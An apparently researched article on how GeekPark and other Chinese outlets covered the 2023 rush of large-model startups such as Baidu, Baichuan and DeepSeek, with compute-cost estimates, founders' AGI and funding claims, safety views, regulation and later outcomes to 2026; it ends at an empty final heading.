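# Wei Shijie and GeekPark's reporting on China's large-model startups in 2023

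## Wei Shijie, GeekPark and the start of China's large-model rush

In the first half of 2023, dozens of Chinese companies, some only weeks old, set out to train large AI models. The American company OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and founders and investors in China wanted a domestic competitor. GeekPark (极客公园), a Chinese technology publication, interviewed some of these founders. The journalist Wei Shijie reportedly covered them for GeekPark.

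No article with Wei's byline has turned up so far, so it is unclear how much of the coverage Wei wrote. Wei's job at GeekPark and the dates Wei held it are also unconfirmed. The Chinese spelling of the name is probably 卫诗婕, but that is a guess, and a search for it brings up an unrelated Hong Kong actress, 卫诗雅. The lack of a byline is only weak evidence that Wei didn't write any of the coverage. Chinese publications put much of their work on the messaging app WeChat, which outside search engines index poorly, and a bylined copy could easily be in the archives of Sina, Huxiu, 36Kr or TMTPost. Until one appears, the coverage can safely be credited only to GeekPark, and there is no basis for attributing any view in it to Wei.

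### A publication with a stake in startups

Zhang Peng started a magazine, *Business Value*, in 2009 and founded GeekPark a year later. According to the World Economic Forum's profile of him, GeekPark was the first organisation to bring the idea of the geek to China, and it serves "geeks and innovators" through an online community and offline events. It publishes online and through a WeChat account and video channel, and it holds an Innovation Festival every January. It also gives awards for new technical products. re:publica's conference biography *Peng Zhang* calls these awards the Oscars of their field, though the wording presumably came from GeekPark. According to Pod Engine's *开始连接LinkStart*, GeekPark added a podcast on technology and business on 26 May 2023.

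GeekPark also did business with the kind of people it wrote about. The re:publica biography lists startup consulting among GeekPark's activities, along with articles and events. A later version, SXSW's *Peng Zhang*, adds investment and changes the company's first aim from enlightening innovators to discovering promising startups. Neither biography names any clients or holdings, and both date from years before the rush, so it is unclear whether GeekPark had invested in any company that trained large models. Still, a firm that advises and funds startups has reasons to stay on good terms with founders, which could affect its interviews with them.

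Few of those interviews are easy to trace. Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026), a profile of the founder of the startup Baichuan, lists three GeekPark pieces: an interview with Wang on 23 July 2023 about his first hundred days, a panel on 16 June 2024 called "Four Large-Model Founders Discuss AGI, Scaling Laws, and Price Wars", and another long conversation with Wang on 14 August 2025. One of the panelists, Zhang Peng, who runs the startup Zhipu AI, shares a name with GeekPark's founder. Only the first piece is from 2023, the year of the rush. Because the list comes from a profile of one man, it is a poor guide to how many founders GeekPark spoke to.

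### Large models and AGI

"Large model" (大模型) is the usual Chinese term for a large neural network, most often a language model, that its developer trains on broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. Chinese writers disagreed about the definition as the term spread. *人工智能大模型* ("Large AI models"), a 2023 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, gives "foundation model" as the English equivalent and reports that writers at least agreed that the term covers both language models and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

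A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. During training, the developer's computers feed it text, compare its prediction of the next word fragment with the actual one, and adjust the parameters slightly to make the prediction more accurate. They repeat this over hundreds of billions of fragments. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is an unreliable assistant because the most likely continuation of a question is sometimes another question. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added a second stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank sample answers, a separate model learns to predict their rankings, and further training makes the main model more likely to produce answers that score well.

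The Tsinghua University report *大型语言模型行业图谱* ("An industry map of large language models"; 朱 and 刘, 2024) credits the second stage with improvements in following instructions that more parameters alone would not have brought. Anyone hoping to catch up therefore had to copy OpenAI's procedure as well as match the size of its model, but OpenAI had published only part of that procedure.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system able to do most of the intellectual work people do. Nobody had one in 2023, and a company could start building large models without promising one, but DeepSeek named AGI as its goal. High-Flyer, a Chinese fund that trades using mathematical models, named its new AI organisation DeepSeek in May 2023. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) reported that High-Flyer meant to pursue human-level AI and do research on AGI, beyond replicating ChatGPT. The difference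 matters to an investor because a company can finish a ChatGPT equivalent and sell it, whereas research towards AGI has no obvious point at which the spending stops.

### Money, chips and people

The amount of computation in a training run is easy to estimate. Each parameter takes part in about six arithmetic operations for each fragment of text: two when the model makes its guess and four when the computers work out the correction. With N parameters and D fragments, the total is roughly

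C ≈ 6 × N × D.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model it announced in 2020, on about 300 billion fragments of text, which took some 3 × 10²³ operations. The A100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that many developers used for training in 2022, can perform about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at best, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need around 80 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand working together would need about a month. Renting a thousand chips for that month would cost close to $1.4 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour.

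A company with venture capital behind it could afford this sum, which may be part of why so many tried. But it pays for only one successful run of a 2020 model, not for trial runs, failures, data preparation or the computing needed to answer users afterwards. Larger models also need far more computation. By the same formula, ten times the parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times as much. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Baichuan, one of the better-funded newcomers, raised $50 million from early backers and then over $300 million more, Li reported in *New unicorn is born*. At Altman's figure, that would pay for about three models like GPT-4, with little left for anything else.

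Skilled staff were a separate problem, because spending more could not quickly increase their number. A training run on a thousand chips can stall when a single chip fails. It can also go wrong numerically after weeks of apparently normal progress, and engineers learn to spot and fix this mostly through experience, which few people anywhere had. DataFunSummit's *China's AI Startup Landscape*, a short survey of the field in 2023, describes recruitment as a bottleneck for many of the new teams. Baichuan was advertising to students in China and abroad, in areas such as language processing and reinforcement learning.

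### From the export controls to the "hundred-model war"

The chips were also harder to get in China than elsewhere. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the most powerful ones, including the A100, and of equipment for making semiconductors. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version for the Chinese market that calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Chips training a model together must constantly pass results to each other, so the slower exchange made big clusters less efficient. Chinese companies could still train models on A800s, and they bought large numbers of them.

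ChatGPT followed a month later. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes the two events as a double shock to China's AI developers. The Chinese government had announced a comprehensive plan for AI five years earlier, and commentators now asked why the breakthrough had happened elsewhere.

By early spring, founders were announcing new companies. DataFunSummit sorted them into well-known bosses, former technology executives and academics. Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan, was among the bosses. According to DataFunSummit, he put in $50 million of his own money and secured $230 million from venture investors. Wang Xiaochuan had run the search engine Sogou before he founded Baichuan in April. Kai-Fu Lee had worked at Apple and Google. According to The Wire China, he was chairman of the venture firm Sinovation Ventures and chief executive of his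 own model startup, 01.AI.

The former executives included Jia Yangqing, who had been a vice president at Alibaba, and Zhou Bowen, who had led AI at the retailer JD. The academics included Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University and Tang Jie of Tsinghua. These categories overlap a good deal. Jiang Daxin, who co-founded StepFun in 2023, had spent more than 16 years at Microsoft Research Asia, a corporate laboratory, and would fit in either group. Not all the startups were new. Zhipu AI, which grew out of Tsinghua research, dates from 2019, and MiniMax from 2021. Both were later among the six startups that Meinhardt and colleagues call "tigers", along with Baichuan, Moonshot AI, StepFun and 01.AI.

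Founders' backgrounds did affect which shortage they felt first. A famous executive could raise money within weeks but then had to find researchers, while a professor had students who could build models but usually had much less money. Some teams avoided the worst of both problems by building models for a particular industry instead of a general-purpose Chinese counterpart to OpenAI's, an approach DataFunSummit describes as the second direction in the field.

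The startups also competed with the country's largest internet companies. Baidu presented its chatbot Wenxin Yiyan, or Ernie Bot in English, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Alibaba showed its own model in April. The Chinese press called the contest 百模大战, the "hundred-model war", which The Information translated as "a war of 100 models". It included Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of startups. The name probably echoes the "thousand-group war" of about 2010, which Wang Huiwen had been through, when many Chinese group-buying websites fought for the same customers and Meituan came out ahead. The Chinese government blocked OpenAI's and Google's services, which raised the stakes by leaving the home market to domestic firms.

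"Hundred" was a rough figure but not an absurd one. Chinese state research institutes counted 79 large models released in the country since 2020, Reuters reported at the end of May 2023. But a count of models overstates the number of serious rivals. Many Chinese labs at first built on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, as Meinhardt and colleagues note. A lab could borrow only Llama's design and pay for a full training run, or it could take Meta's trained parameters and adjust them with a modest amount of Chinese text, which costs a small fraction as much. Both kinds of product were released as new large models, and an outsider could not easily tell them apart at a launch event.

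People had little besides launch events to judge the models by. In *"Chinese-Style" OpenAI's "Crazy" 200 Days*, published on the technology site TMTPost on 23 June, 林 (2023) found the Chinese models much alike and not yet commercially usable. Lee told The Information later in the year that companies were still proving they could build a good model at all, and that revenue would be the test for those that did. Some startups did not get that far. 于 had already written in May of founders changing direction or retreating once the big companies moved in. At the end of June, less than five months after Wang Huiwen announced his startup, Light Years Beyond, Meituan agreed to buy it after he stepped back because of his health.

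## How the 2023 articles presented founders' AGI claims and money

GeekPark's community for startup founders, Founder Park, published an interview with Baidu's founder and chief executive, Robin Li, on 24 March 2023, eight days after Baidu presented its chatbot Wenxin Yiyan. The title, *李彦宏复盘文心一言* (2023), means roughly "Robin Li reviews Wenxin Yiyan", and the rest of the headline is a question about how far the chatbot was from GPT-4. The interviewers were Zhang Peng of GeekPark; Luo Yihang, founder of the technology site PingWest; and Jiang Tao, founder of the programmers' network CSDN.

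Baidu was hardly a startup, but Founder Park aimed the interview at startup founders. The summary line is about what founders should do now that the industry has taken its first step, and the introduction quotes Robin Li telling startups that they needn't worry at all about whether the market is big enough. The introduction is also frank about Baidu's position, opening with the remark that Li of course knew there was a gap and adding that GPT-4 had widened it. The headline and introduction compare Baidu with OpenAI's products and don't mention AGI.

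Zhang's first question was much friendlier: he called Baidu's speed surprising and asked about a rumoured 40-day sprint. Robin Li had never heard of it. He said Baidu had worked on language models since 2019 and, after ChatGPT, felt swept along by public opinion. Its new model did badly in early internal tests, but he announced a March release over his team's doubts to make them work faster. The team took this to mean 31 March, but he chose the 16th because he was attending a business forum on the 17th and thought people would find him hypocritical if he talked about anything other than the model. He was fairly satisfied with the model by then, but publicity clearly had a lot to do with the date.

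### One or two months behind

Zhang later called the comparison with ChatGPT somewhat unfair to Baidu, then asked which past version of ChatGPT Wenxin Yiyan matched. Robin Li said the gap was perhaps one or two months. He said that in an internal test about two months before the interview, Baidu's model scored about 40 points below ChatGPT, and the team thought it could fix the weaknesses in a little over a month. A month later, he said, the team had fixed most of them, but when it tested both systems again, Baidu's model was 70 points behind.

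The two statements can both be true, though they seem to conflict. If Baidu gained 40 points in that month and the gap grew by 30, ChatGPT must have gained 70. A product that is 70 points behind a rival gaining 70 points a month is one month behind it, and at those rates it never catches up. Two tests are far too few to establish a rate, and Robin Li didn't explain the scale. Still, "one or two months" makes sense only as a comparison with OpenAI's past level. The introduction uses a safer version, in which Li says Baidu was at about ChatGPT's January level and that everyone had forgotten what January was like.

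He defended releasing an imperfect product on commercial grounds, arguing that the technology had value to Baidu only if customers would pay for it, and that their willingness to pay would prove its value despite its faults. He also said that if people in China could use ChatGPT freely, he might not have built a direct counterpart and would have preferred to try something new. This is an unusually modest account of the project, since it makes Wenxin Yiyan partly a substitute for a product that Chinese users couldn't get.

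Founder Park took more for granted in its other headlines that spring. The summary line of *千人联名叫停 AI 研究？* (2023), a 29 March piece on an open letter calling for a pause in AI research, places the letter in the "Pre AGI" era, as though AGI were on its way. *张鹏对谈王俊煜、李志飞* (2023), published on 12 April, is a conversation between Zhang and two entrepreneurs about plugins, the add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services. Its title is about how plugins would overturn the structure of the internet, with no hint of doubt. They did not, and OpenAI withdrew them the following year. One of the guests, Li Zhifei, ran Mobvoi, a company that was training its own large model. The title of another conversation with model founders, *和大模型创业者聊一聊* ("A chat with large-model founders"), is about where the opportunities for Chinese founders lay. A headline is weak evidence of how an interview went, though, and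 the interview with Robin Li was tougher than its opening questions suggested.

### Wang Xiaochuan's "uncharted territory"

GeekPark published its interview with Wang Xiaochuan on 23 July, just over 100 days after he founded Baichuan on 10 April. Tech Buzz China lists the title but not the text. In the title, Wang says in the first person that after 100 days he is sure he has found an "uncharted territory" (无人区) of his own. GeekPark put his name and a colon before the claim, attributing it to him. But it did not add a question about the claim, though it had done so with Baidu and GPT-4, and a reader who saw only the title would have learned little more than that Wang was confident.

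The Chinese term literally means "no-man's-land". Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, popularized it in business speech in 2016, when he used it to describe a company with nobody left to follow. It is an odd fit for Baichuan, which had OpenAI to follow. Wang had set the company up to develop a Chinese version of OpenAI, according to Jiemian News' *Sougou founder Wang Xiaochuan joins large model race*.

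The title fits at least two readings. Wang liked to say that Baichuan would be one step slower than OpenAI in its ideals but three steps faster in putting the technology to use, according to *百川智能联创全员出走* (2026) by the business outlet Damo Finance. The open ground could therefore be applications. It could also be life science and medicine, since Damo Finance quotes him as saying, when he founded the company, that he wanted to spend the next twenty years contributing to those fields.

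Neither statement is a claim about AGI, unless Wang meant AGI by "ideals". Tech Buzz China quotes him, without a date, as saying that 99.99% of people underestimate the change that large models will bring. That could be true even of systems well short of AGI. His more definite promises in 2023 were about how his company's model would rank and when it would be released. According to a headline from the day he announced the company, he expected to release "China's best large model" within the year. The headline appears on *百川智能*, a page that collects the technology site DoNews's coverage of Baichuan.

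By 23 July Wang had $50 million from early backers and two published models. Baichuan released the first, the 7-billion-parameter baichuan-7B, on 15 June. It worked in Chinese and English and was free to download. The company said, according to Jiemian News, that the model could handle 50% more data than other Chinese models of similar size, and that Peking and Tsinghua universities had begun using it for research. Baichuan released the second model, with 13 billion parameters, on 11 July.

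Two models in a hundred days sounds like a lot, but the first was cheap to train. Baichuan trained it on about 1.2 trillion fragments of text, so the usual estimate gives

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 5 × 10²² operations,

or about a sixth of what GPT-3 took. A thousand A100 chips could do this in about five days, for roughly $230,000 in rent. That is less than half of one percent of what Wang had raised, although staff, data and failed attempts would have cost much more. Meta had already released a model of the same size in February. So baichuan-7B was good evidence that Wang could put together a competent team quickly. It was no evidence that Baichuan was anywhere near AGI, or in a place that nobody had been before.

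Most of the money and the larger claims came after the interview:

| Date in 2023 | What happened | What Wang or Baichuan claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Wang announces Baichuan | It will release China's best large model within the year |
| 15 June | Baichuan releases baichuan-7B | It has the best results on several leaderboards |
| 11 July | Baichuan releases its 13-billion-parameter model | |
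| 23 July | GeekPark publishes its interview | Wang has found his "uncharted territory" |
| August | Baichuan begins testing Baichuan-53B, for businesses | China's race is still open to companies other than the giants |
| 6 September | Baichuan releases Baichuan 2, in two sizes | It has overtaken Meta's Llama 2 |
| 17 October | Baichuan announces over $300 million in new funding | More than 80% of its staff work in research and development |
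| 30 October | Baichuan releases Baichuan2-192K | It can take in 350,000 characters at once, more than Anthropic's Claude 2 |
| 19 December | Baichuan opens its Baichuan2-Turbo models to business customers | |

In Li Jingya's *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*, which Jiemian published in August, Wang was optimistic about the race because of open-source models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. He said the United States had clearly embraced them, while China's direction was still uncertain. In Pandaily's *Baichuan Unveils 3rd Large Model*, he predicted that 80% of companies would eventually use open-source models and said that continuous technical progress would "generate its own business model". The claim about a business model is doubtful, because improving a free model doesn't bring in money by itself. Yuan's *Chinese AI startup Baichuan announces open-source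 Baichuan 2* reported that companies could use Baichuan 2 commercially for free. To earn money, Baichuan needed customers for something else, such as its 53-billion-parameter model.

Claims to have the best model were also hard to check. According to Pandaily, the stream of new models since March had confused people, and when the market researcher IDC compared 14 Chinese suppliers in July, its report set off an argument. Wang's claim about Llama 2 was at least specific, and reporters handled it in different ways. DoNews put the claim after his name and a colon, much as GeekPark had done in July. TMTPost put the word "claims" in its headline, *Baichuan Intelligence Claims Its Product Surpasses Meta's Llama* (2023). Even if Wang was right, Llama 2 was well below GPT-4, so surpassing it didn't make Baichuan a Chinese OpenAI.

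TMTPost also reported that Baichuan expected to release a trillion-parameter model in the fourth quarter and a "super application" early in 2024. The model would have been unlike anything Baichuan had published. If Baichuan had trained it on the 2.6 trillion fragments used for Baichuan 2, using every parameter for each fragment, the same arithmetic gives a chip cost of about $70 million for one successful run. A design that uses only some of the parameters for each fragment would cost less. Still, Baichuan's publicly known funding in September was $50 million, and TMTPost's readers would have had reason to ask where the rest was coming from. DoNews's fourth-quarter headlines include the October funding but no trillion-parameter model.

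### Liang Wenfeng and "We're going to do AGI"

Two months before GeekPark's interview with Wang, the business publication Dark Waves (暗涌Waves) published one with Liang Wenfeng, the founder of High-Flyer and DeepSeek. The reporter, Yu Lili, asked whether he would train a general large model or one for a particular field such as finance. "We're going to do AGI," Liang said, in Cosmia Nebula's English translation. He said DeepSeek would start with language models, then add vision, and leave applications to others for now.

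Liang argued that language models already had the first traits of AGI and were probably a necessary step towards it. He also suspected that human thinking might be a process of language, and that people who believe they are thinking are really "weaving language" in their heads. If so, a system that had mastered language might develop into a human-like general intelligence.

The last step depends heavily on Liang's suspicion about human thought, and there is evidence against that suspicion. Some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic and play chess, which suggests that much thinking happens without words. Liang could still be right about machines, because a model may learn to reason from text even if people don't reason in words. He called the idea a conjecture he wanted to test, and later said that finding out whether it was true excited him most.

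Yu moved on from Liang's claim about AGI to ask about the cost of research. His claim is bolder than anything traceable to Wang in 2023, but it is just as hard to check because Yu never asked what he meant by AGI, how he would recognise it or when he expected it.

Yu pressed Liang on where the research budget would come from, how he could keep it up, and what his business model was. Liang answered that High-Flyer would pay and could redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. He was talking to other funders too, but said a company that put research first would struggle to raise money from venture capitalists, who needed products soon and wanted to sell their stakes eventually. When Yu called unlimited spending on research crazy for a commercial company, he conceded that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for it. He added that OpenAI's early investors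 hadn't thought about returns either. That is fair to say of the donors who backed OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, but less so of the first investors in the for-profit arm it set up in 2019, who could earn up to 100 times their money.

Yu often attributed her doubts to other people. She said, for example, that "some people" would suspect a trading fund of talking up AI to draw attention to its real business. Liang replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. Yu's introduction was far more admiring than her questions, describing High-Flyer as a hidden AI giant and its staff's curiosity as its greatest weapon. The headline describes the spending as "madness", which in context is closer to praise than criticism. The interview with Robin Li, by contrast, was gentle but had a fairly tough headline.

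### What the money was supposed to prove

Yu treated money mainly as an entry requirement. One of her questions assumed that nobody could compete without investing $300 million. The translation of her introduction gives a starting cost of 50 million yuan, or about $7 million, which is so much lower that the translator may have written yuan where Yu had dollars. The introduction also repeats a common belief that a company needed at least 10,000 A100 chips to train a large model from scratch. High-Flyer had about that many in Firefly II, a computer it had spent 1 billion yuan on in 2021. Yu cited a report that no more than five companies in China had more than 10,000 such processors.

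Both thresholds are too high if "large model" includes the models startups were releasing. Ten thousand A100s working at normal efficiency could train GPT-3 in about three days and baichuan-7B in half a day. Baichuan published its first two models with $50 million, a sixth of Yu's figure. The thresholds make more sense as what a startup needed to compete with GPT-4 and whatever OpenAI did next. Baichuan didn't have enough money for that until October, when its total reached about $350 million.

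Yu also treated money as a risk. She called the computer a "money burner" and said such chips usually lose 20% of their value a year, which on 1 billion yuan of equipment would be up to 200 million yuan in the first year. Liang hadn't calculated the loss exactly but thought it was smaller, because old Nvidia cards sold well second-hand. He said electricity and maintenance came to only about 1% of the hardware cost a year. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano, which makes sense if the family can afford it and has people eager to play. When Yu asked how to tell believers in AI from speculators, he said believers were more likely to buy chips in bulk or sign long contracts than to rent for a short time. This test is convenient for him to propose because High-Flyer passes it easily, and it measures commitment rather than whether the idea is good.

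Jiemian's coverage of Baichuan came closest to treating money as proof of merit. Li Jingya reported the October funding under the headline "New unicorn is born", a unicorn being a startup valued at over $1 billion. The investors included Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi. Alibaba and Tencent had their own large models and rented out computing power, so the prospect of owning part of a possible rival, or gaining a large customer, may have attracted them as much as Wang's technology did. Their investment shows that they considered Baichuan worth the risk, but it doesn't show that its models were the best in China.

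Each founder's source of funding may also have affected what he was willing to promise. Liang said venture investors wanted products quickly, and Wang, who had taken outside money from the start, was promising a "super application" within about a year of founding Baichuan. Liang, who had a trading fund to cover his costs, could tell a reporter that AGI research made no commercial sense.

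## Doubts and risk questions in 2023, and what happened next

GeekPark's doubts in 2023 were mostly about whether Chinese companies could catch up, as in the interview questions to Robin Li about Baidu and OpenAI. The interview's introduction included only one commercial worry, about the size of the market, along with Li's dismissal of it.

Of the five known pieces on AI that GeekPark or Founder Park published in 2023, one, a Founder Park article of 29 March, was about safety. It covered an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The other four headlines don't mention misuse, loss of control, regulation or alignment (making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend). Five pieces are a small sample, and an interviewer can ask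 about safety without putting it in the headline, so this doesn't show that GeekPark ignored the subject. But GeekPark doesn't seem to have expected safety to attract founders.

### Too many models and too few customers

TMTPost raised many more commercial doubts. Besides finding the models much alike, 林 complained in June that companies were building them with "PPT", the usual Chinese name for presentation slides. SenseTime, one of China's best-known AI companies, had little more than ten customers for its large model. An industry insider described a listed company whose system crashed promptly after the company connected it to an internet giant's model.

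Mobvoi, whose founder Li Zhifei had discussed plugins with Founder Park in April, applied to list in Hong Kong at the end of May. 林 found no revenue from large models in its prospectus, but the revenue figure was for 2022 and Mobvoi announced its large model only in April 2023, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. 林 had better evidence from possible buyers. One supplier said it would never work with an AI company for long because of the price, and some manufacturers planned to stay only long enough to learn the methods before building their own teams.

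Zhang Xin, co-founder of a computing company, told Lin that training GPT-3 on a thousand chips for a month cost over $12 million. That is about $17 per chip per hour. Renting a chip cost around $2 an hour, so he was probably including the price of buying the chips. He also said that nobody had managed to train a large model on commercial Chinese chips. He was exaggerating, since Huawei had trained a 200-billion-parameter model on its own chips in 2021, but the startups did depend on Nvidia.

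Unreliable answers also worried customers. When someone asked ChatGPT which drug to use for closed-angle glaucoma, it named atropine, which can make the condition worse, instead of pilocarpine, the correct answer. Lin treated such errors as an obstacle to sales, but this one could also have harmed a patient.

Stock-market investors were less worried. The game developer Kunlun Wanwei said its AI products had earned nothing, yet its shares had risen by more than 80% since March, according to Jiemian's *Is the age of Large Language Models just arrived* (2023).

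In July, Lin Yonghua, vice president and chief engineer of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told Tencent's technology news service that the rush resembled the boom in computer vision ten years earlier (Tencent Technology, 2023). In 2015 a neural network called ResNet made fewer errors than people did on a well-known image test, 3.57% against 5.1%. Startups adapted it, climbed a public leaderboard and used their rank to raise money. By her figures, more than 4,000 AI companies worldwide had funding at the peak in 2017, but only 600 or 700 did in 2020. A few uses, such as recognising faces and number plates, had spread widely, but in most others the systems weren't accurate or robust enough.

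Lin advised most companies to adapt an open-source model, because training their own would repeat work already done. The advice suited her institute, which had just released such a model. She said that in early June it was the only bilingual Chinese base model open to commercial use. The advice was still sensible for a startup with little money, because a training run took two or three months and developers couldn't know at the start how the model would turn out. Huang Tiejun, who headed the same institute, told Cheng (2023) of China Daily that a large model in itself never keeps competitors out.

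Kai-Fu Lee disagreed with some of this. When he introduced his startup 01.AI that summer, his venture firm, Sinovation Ventures (2023), listed common opinions it considered mistaken or narrow, including that only giants could afford large models and that China had too many startups. Later that year he forecast a shakeout to The Information, but 01.AI had just raised money at a $1 billion valuation, so he could expect his company to survive. Li Di, chief executive of the chatbot company Xiaoice, said in TMTPost's *Exclusive Interview With Xiaoice CEO Li Di* (2024) that he had believed the dust would settle by the first quarter of 2024, with more than 100 models indistinguishable from each other.

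### Safety in other publications and in the rules

Tencent Technology's interview with Lin devoted far more space to safety. Its introduction began with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, who had told the institute's June conference that he hoped young researchers would find a way for superintelligent systems to improve people's lives without controlling them. The interviewer asked Lin whether it was time to brake and whether pulling out the network cable would be enough.

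Lin thought Chinese models weren't powerful enough to need slowing down. Slowing them too early might even create a bubble, she said, and the main task was to regulate how people used them. She was more afraid of misuse, such as someone hacking a security camera and removing a person from the live picture. If the delay stayed under 100 milliseconds, nobody watching would notice. Small models could already do this, and she didn't know how anyone would stop it.

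According to the introduction, Lin had also been wondering how developers could put truth, goodness and beauty into a model during its basic training, instead of relying on alignment at the end. The usual alignment method is training on human rankings, which OpenAI used for ChatGPT. By that stage the model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, including any about deceit and cruelty. Developers could intervene earlier by choosing the text differently, but it is hard to say which texts teach good values, and Lin didn't propose a method.

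So a Chinese technology journalist could ask about loss of control in 2023 and get a serious answer. But Lin worked for a research institute and had no venture investors to reassure. A founder might have answered differently, or might not have been asked. Judging by GeekPark's headlines, TMTPost's article, which was mostly about sales, was closer to normal startup coverage.

An unsigned text from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) went further than Lin. It warned of false information, of harm from systems that escape control or fall into the wrong hands, and of existential risk on the scale of nuclear weapons or pandemics. But it dates from 2024, since it refers to a Beijing safety meeting on 10 March "this year". The author is probably Zhang Yaqin, the institute's dean, because the text describes in the first person an October 2023 dialogue that he convened with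 Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao.

Under the proposals, developers would have to register systems above certain capability thresholds, including open-source copies, and immediately shut down any system that crossed a red line, along with all its copies. Companies building the most advanced models would spend 10% of their investment on risk research. For Baichuan, which had raised about $350 million by October 2023, that would have meant $35 million, or about 150 times the estimated chip rent for training baichuan-7B. Recalling every copy of an open-source model would be much harder than paying for research, because a developer can't delete files that other people have already downloaded.

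The Chinese government's rules dealt with narrower risks. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or internal use. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", keep out content such as incitement to subvert the state, use lawful sources of training data, and label generated images and video. When they find illegal content, they must remove it, correct the model and report the matter. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the authorities.

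The April draft had required generated content to be true and accurate, which no language model developer could guarantee. The final version requires effective measures to improve accuracy. It has no provisions on loss of control. Safety was an immediate practical concern for founders in 2023 because these procedures determined when a company could open its chatbot to the public. Baichuan and Zhipu were among the first to do so, at the end of August.

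### What became of the commercial doubts

The concern that there were too many similar models proved right, though Li Di got the date wrong. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) described a sharp fall in the number of models on show at China's main AI conference, where there had still been more than 100 a year earlier. Prices fell sooner. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a very cheap model, and Alibaba and Baidu cut their own prices within weeks. In June GeekPark held a panel on AGI and price wars, whose speakers included Wang and Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin.

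Baichuan was one of the companies that stopped competing to build general-purpose models. It raised 5 billion yuan in 2024, but in spring 2025 it closed its unit for financial customers and then concentrated on medicine. Wang told staff that the company had spread itself too thin. GeekPark published another long interview with him on 14 August 2025. In the title, as Tech Buzz China translates it, Wang says he will stop pleasing others as the top student and solve his own problem.

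GeekPark had again based the headline on the founder's description of himself. This one is partly an admission, since promising China's best large model and claiming to beat Llama 2 were what a top student would do. He had talked about medicine when he founded the company, so it was not an excuse he invented in 2025. Wang argues that medicine is not a niche because any AI technology has a use there. According to Damo Finance's 2026 headline, all the co-founders had left, perhaps because they were less convinced or had better offers.

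Lee was also right to forecast a shakeout, which affected his own company. In December 2024, he said that 01.AI refused to burn money on unprofitable traffic (Sun, 2024, *AGI Likely to Occur in Seven Years, Says 01.Ai Founder Lee*). Within weeks, 01.AI had given up training the largest models. In February 2026, the Fudan University page *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE* (2026) emphasized teams of AI agents for businesses.

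But the people who thought only giants could afford to compete were wrong. Zhipu, now also called Z.AI, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. By September its market value was $66 billion, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026), and DeepSeek's valuation was about $74 billion. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that anyone can download. Moonshot said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent were among Moonshot's investors, so the giants shared in this success.

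Caixin Global (2026) attributed Moonshot's early growth to its chatbot Kimi's ability to handle long documents. Kimi could take in 200,000 Chinese characters in October 2023 and 2 million a few months later. Moonshot claimed 36 million monthly users by November 2024. Then DeepSeek's advances in early 2025 turned investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality, and Moonshot cut its advertising, dropped one model and put its resources into the next. In Geopolitechs' *Kai-Fu Lee‘s latest remarks on LLM and China's AI industry*, Lee had already called heavy promotion a waste of money unless the product was good enough to keep its users.

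The worry about paying customers proved largely right inside China. At a January 2026 event transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), Tang Jie of Zhipu recalled that when his company opened its chatbot in 2023, there were already a dozen big models, and none drew as many users as expected. He concluded that chat alone didn't solve real problems, and in 2025 Zhipu bet on coding instead. Yao Shunyu of Tencent said at the same event that Chinese businesses were still reluctant to pay. Graylin and colleagues also found in July that, except for video, running models for Chinese users brought in little money and growth came from abroad.

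Hardly anyone in 2023 seems to have expected foreign customers to rescue Chinese model startups. Moonshot's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a full year, rose from $200 million in April 2026 to $300 million in June. It was also discussing revenue-sharing deals under which Microsoft, Amazon and Google would host Kimi. That revenue is substantial, but a $50 billion valuation is about 170 times the June figure. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) gave the need for cash as one reason for a possible second listing in Shanghai. Zhipu had lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of just over 300 million. The computer-vision boom also looked healthy at its peak, so high valuations can't show whether Lin's warning of another bust will prove right.

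Chinese developers continued to depend on foreign chips, but this didn't stop the leading companies. People at the 2026 conference told Graylin that Huawei's chips were roughly two generations behind the best international ones. They also said Chinese developers still trained their most advanced models largely on Nvidia-class hardware through partners abroad. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said at the January event that delivering current projects used up most of China's computing power, while OpenAI had plenty left for exploring new designs. Tang thought the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

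### AGI and safety by 2026

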